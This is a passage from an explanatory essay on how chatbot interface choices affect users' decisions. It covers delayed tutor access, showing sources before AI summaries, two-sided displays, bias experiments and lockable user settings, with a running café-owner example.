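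The researchers had predicted that the delay would improve results. But students with free access scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those without a tutor, while students who had to wait scored only 0.13 higher, a gain that could have been due to chance. The 0.21 gap between the two tutor groups fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it only suggests that the delay lowered scores.

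Students with free access read for nearly six minutes on average before asking the tutor anything, then used it more as they went along. Those who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as the tutor became available. Fischer and colleagues think that free access let students clear up confusion as it arose. The group that waited also had ten fewer minutes with the tutor, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the order and how much from the lost time.

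When asked how long someone should read before using the tutor, students said about 16 minutes on average, even longer than the imposed delay. The students who had to wait were slightly overconfident about their scores, given how little they had gained.

The students needed help understanding an economics text and, unlike the café owner, weren't hoping for a particular answer. A delay might still help her by giving her time to absorb a disappointing reply before she asks again. But if she needs the chatbot to explain her obligations under a lease, waiting would only leave her confused for longer.

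An interface can instead change what people see first. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to consider buying products such as a camera and a dog leash for a friend. Participants read customer reviews either before or after an AI summary. The researchers had edited the summaries to be positive or negative, and some contradicted the reviews.

The summary moved people's opinion of a product by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came first, but only 0.4 points when it came after the reviews. The reviews had a similar influence in either position. Participants consistently rated the reviews more helpful, even when the summary had moved them more. Because the researchers wrote the positive and negative versions themselves, less influence doesn't necessarily mean better judgment. But it makes sense to show the sources before the AI's summary to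 users who want to form their own view of the evidence. The café owner could do the same by reading a month of sales figures from a similar café before asking a chatbot what they mean.

### Showing both sides

An AI can also help people weigh the evidence without giving a verdict. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared this approach with ordinary recommendations. Its 290 participants judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some had no AI. Others got a yes-or-no recommendation, with or without extra help, from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Another group could explore the evidence and the AI's uncertainty but got no recommendation.

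Accuracy was similar in all the groups, but people who got recommendations needed less evidence to say yes. Suppose, for example, that two people each judge 200 sets of words, half of which contain the theme. The first correctly accepts 60 sets and wrongly accepts 10. The second correctly accepts 70 and wrongly accepts 20. Counting the sets they correctly reject, both are right 150 times, but the second needs less evidence to say yes.

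People who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same threshold as those without AI. They also took longer, averaging 48.5 seconds per set compared with 28.9 for people who got only a recommendation. Adding an explanation to the recommendation didn't restore the threshold and may have lowered it further.

A lower threshold wasn't necessarily worse in this task, because people without AI were very reluctant to say a theme was present. It would be riskier for the café owner, who already leans towards yes. If a recommendation affected her in the same way, she might decide that 1,500 passers-by a day was enough, when she had planned to require 1,800. Her written criterion would make the change easy to see.

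Giving users control over a two-sided display can reintroduce bias. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Experience*, tracked the eye movements of 40 people as they explored topics such as universal basic income. The participants used one tool that showed arguments for and against side by side, and another that showed a debate between AI characters they could choose or edit.

The debate did no better than the plain lists at drawing attention to opposing arguments or changing people's beliefs. Participants chose about one more character who agreed with them than who disagreed. Some chose only characters on their own side, and the researchers left those trials out of the main comparison, which probably made the debate tool look better than it was. The sample was small, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. Even so, an interface meant to counter one-sidedness should probably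 choose the opposing speakers itself.

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British organisation that applies behavioural science to policy, tested AI advice on a wider range of biases. In BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), 3,793 adults in the UK and US worked through short problems. One group had no AI, and another could choose to consult a chatbot. Two more groups had to use the chatbot before answering. It gave one group direct advice and encouraged the other to reflect.

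Direct advice reduced three of the four biases that BIT measured:

- Having already paid a large fee for a meeting room, instead of a small deposit, made people 29 percentage points more likely to keep it when a better room became free. With direct advice, the difference was 16 points.
- One unlucky journey made people 32 points more likely to switch to a route that was usually worse. With direct advice, the difference was 10 points.
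- Seeing the number 50,000 instead of 100 raised the typical estimate of daily births in the US by about 24,000. With direct advice, it raised the estimate by about 2,000.

The third result may be weak evidence of how people reason, since a chatbot can supply the number of births. Direct advice made the fourth bias worse. A magazine offered an online subscription and a more expensive bundle of print and online access. Adding a print-only option at the same price as the bundle made the bundle more popular among people who received advice, but not among people without AI. In BIT's own tests, the chatbot sometimes warned that the extra option was there to push people towards the bundle, then recommended the bundle anyway.

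Encouraging people to reflect was less effective than giving direct advice in the meeting room and journey problems. When BIT removed the chatbot and set two similar problems, the groups no longer differed. Any benefit seems to have depended on having the tool, so the café owner couldn't count on it after switching to another chatbot.

In the group without AI, 94% of people finished the survey, compared with 70% of those who got direct advice and 65% of those who were encouraged to reflect. If impatient people were more likely to leave, the chatbot may have looked more effective than it was. Also, none of the problems gave people much reason to want a particular answer.

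### What users can lock

Commercial assistants already include parts of these designs. By late 2025, ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini all let users save standing instructions and start chats that didn't draw on memory. ChatGPT also had a study mode that guided students with questions instead of simply giving them answers. These features were soft commitment devices at best, because the person who turned one on could turn it off at any time.

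ChatGPT's parental controls, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, came closer to a lock. A parent could set hours when a teenager couldn't use ChatGPT, or turn off its memory. The teenager could unlink the account, but OpenAI would notify the parent. None of the three assistants seems to have offered adults a similar way to bind themselves. Companies change these products often, so the settings may work differently now.

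The name of a setting can also mislead. Leung and Urminsky point out that the "more balanced" option in Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing set a conversational style between friendly and informative, and had nothing to do with showing both sides. Bing sometimes broadened a slanted query on its own, turning "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons", but it did so inconsistently, and slanted questions about caffeine still shifted users' beliefs.

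It wouldn't be hard to build an assistant that locks a saved instruction. It could delay any change until the next day, like the phone app that delayed changes to screen-time limits. It could also print the current instruction at the top of each transcript, along with the number of earlier chats on the same question. The café owner could still open a different chatbot, but her friend would at least see an accurate record from the one she had agreed to use.

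### Who chooses the default

Most people will probably never look for such a setting, so the assistant's default behaviour matters more. Leung and Urminsky argue that search engines designed to give the most relevant results have, in effect, made narrow searching the default. A company also chooses a default when it lets its chatbot answer slanted questions as asked.

Companies have commercial reasons to avoid the stricter designs. Buçinca and colleagues' participants disliked the most effective designs, many of BIT's participants gave up when they had to use the chatbot, and users tend to prefer chatbots that agree with them. Broader answers are easier to sell. Leung and Urminsky surveyed 101 people and found that 84% were interested in a "Search Broadly" button, although people don't always use the features they say they want.

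Broader answers don't suit every question. Someone who asks when the Eiffel Tower opens doesn't need to know its height. Leung and Urminsky also warn that on subjects with a lot of misinformation, such as where Barack Obama was born, broader results could expose some people to false claims they would otherwise have missed. A broad default also leaves the company to decide what counts as balance. For the café, it would have to decide whether a balanced answer covers only the finances or also how much the owner hates her job. Users should at least be able to see that the chatbot has broadened their question, because otherwise they can't object to the company's idea of balance.

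Letting people choose their own restrictions respects their autonomy, but they may choose badly. The students in Fischer and colleagues' experiment favoured a longer wait than the one that seemed to hold them back. Fischer and colleagues warn that paternalistic rules based on such beliefs can backfire. But a bad personal rule affects only the person who chose it, whereas a company's default can affect millions of people who never asked for it.

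The evidence best supports making broader answers a visible default that users can switch off. Designs that make users wait or answer first should be optional for now, because they have had mixed results and can make people resist good advice. A lock is easiest to justify when users choose it before they ask the question and can decide when it ends. For example, once the café owner has signed the lease, she should be able to stop the AI from repeating the case against opening whenever she asks for help with the menu.
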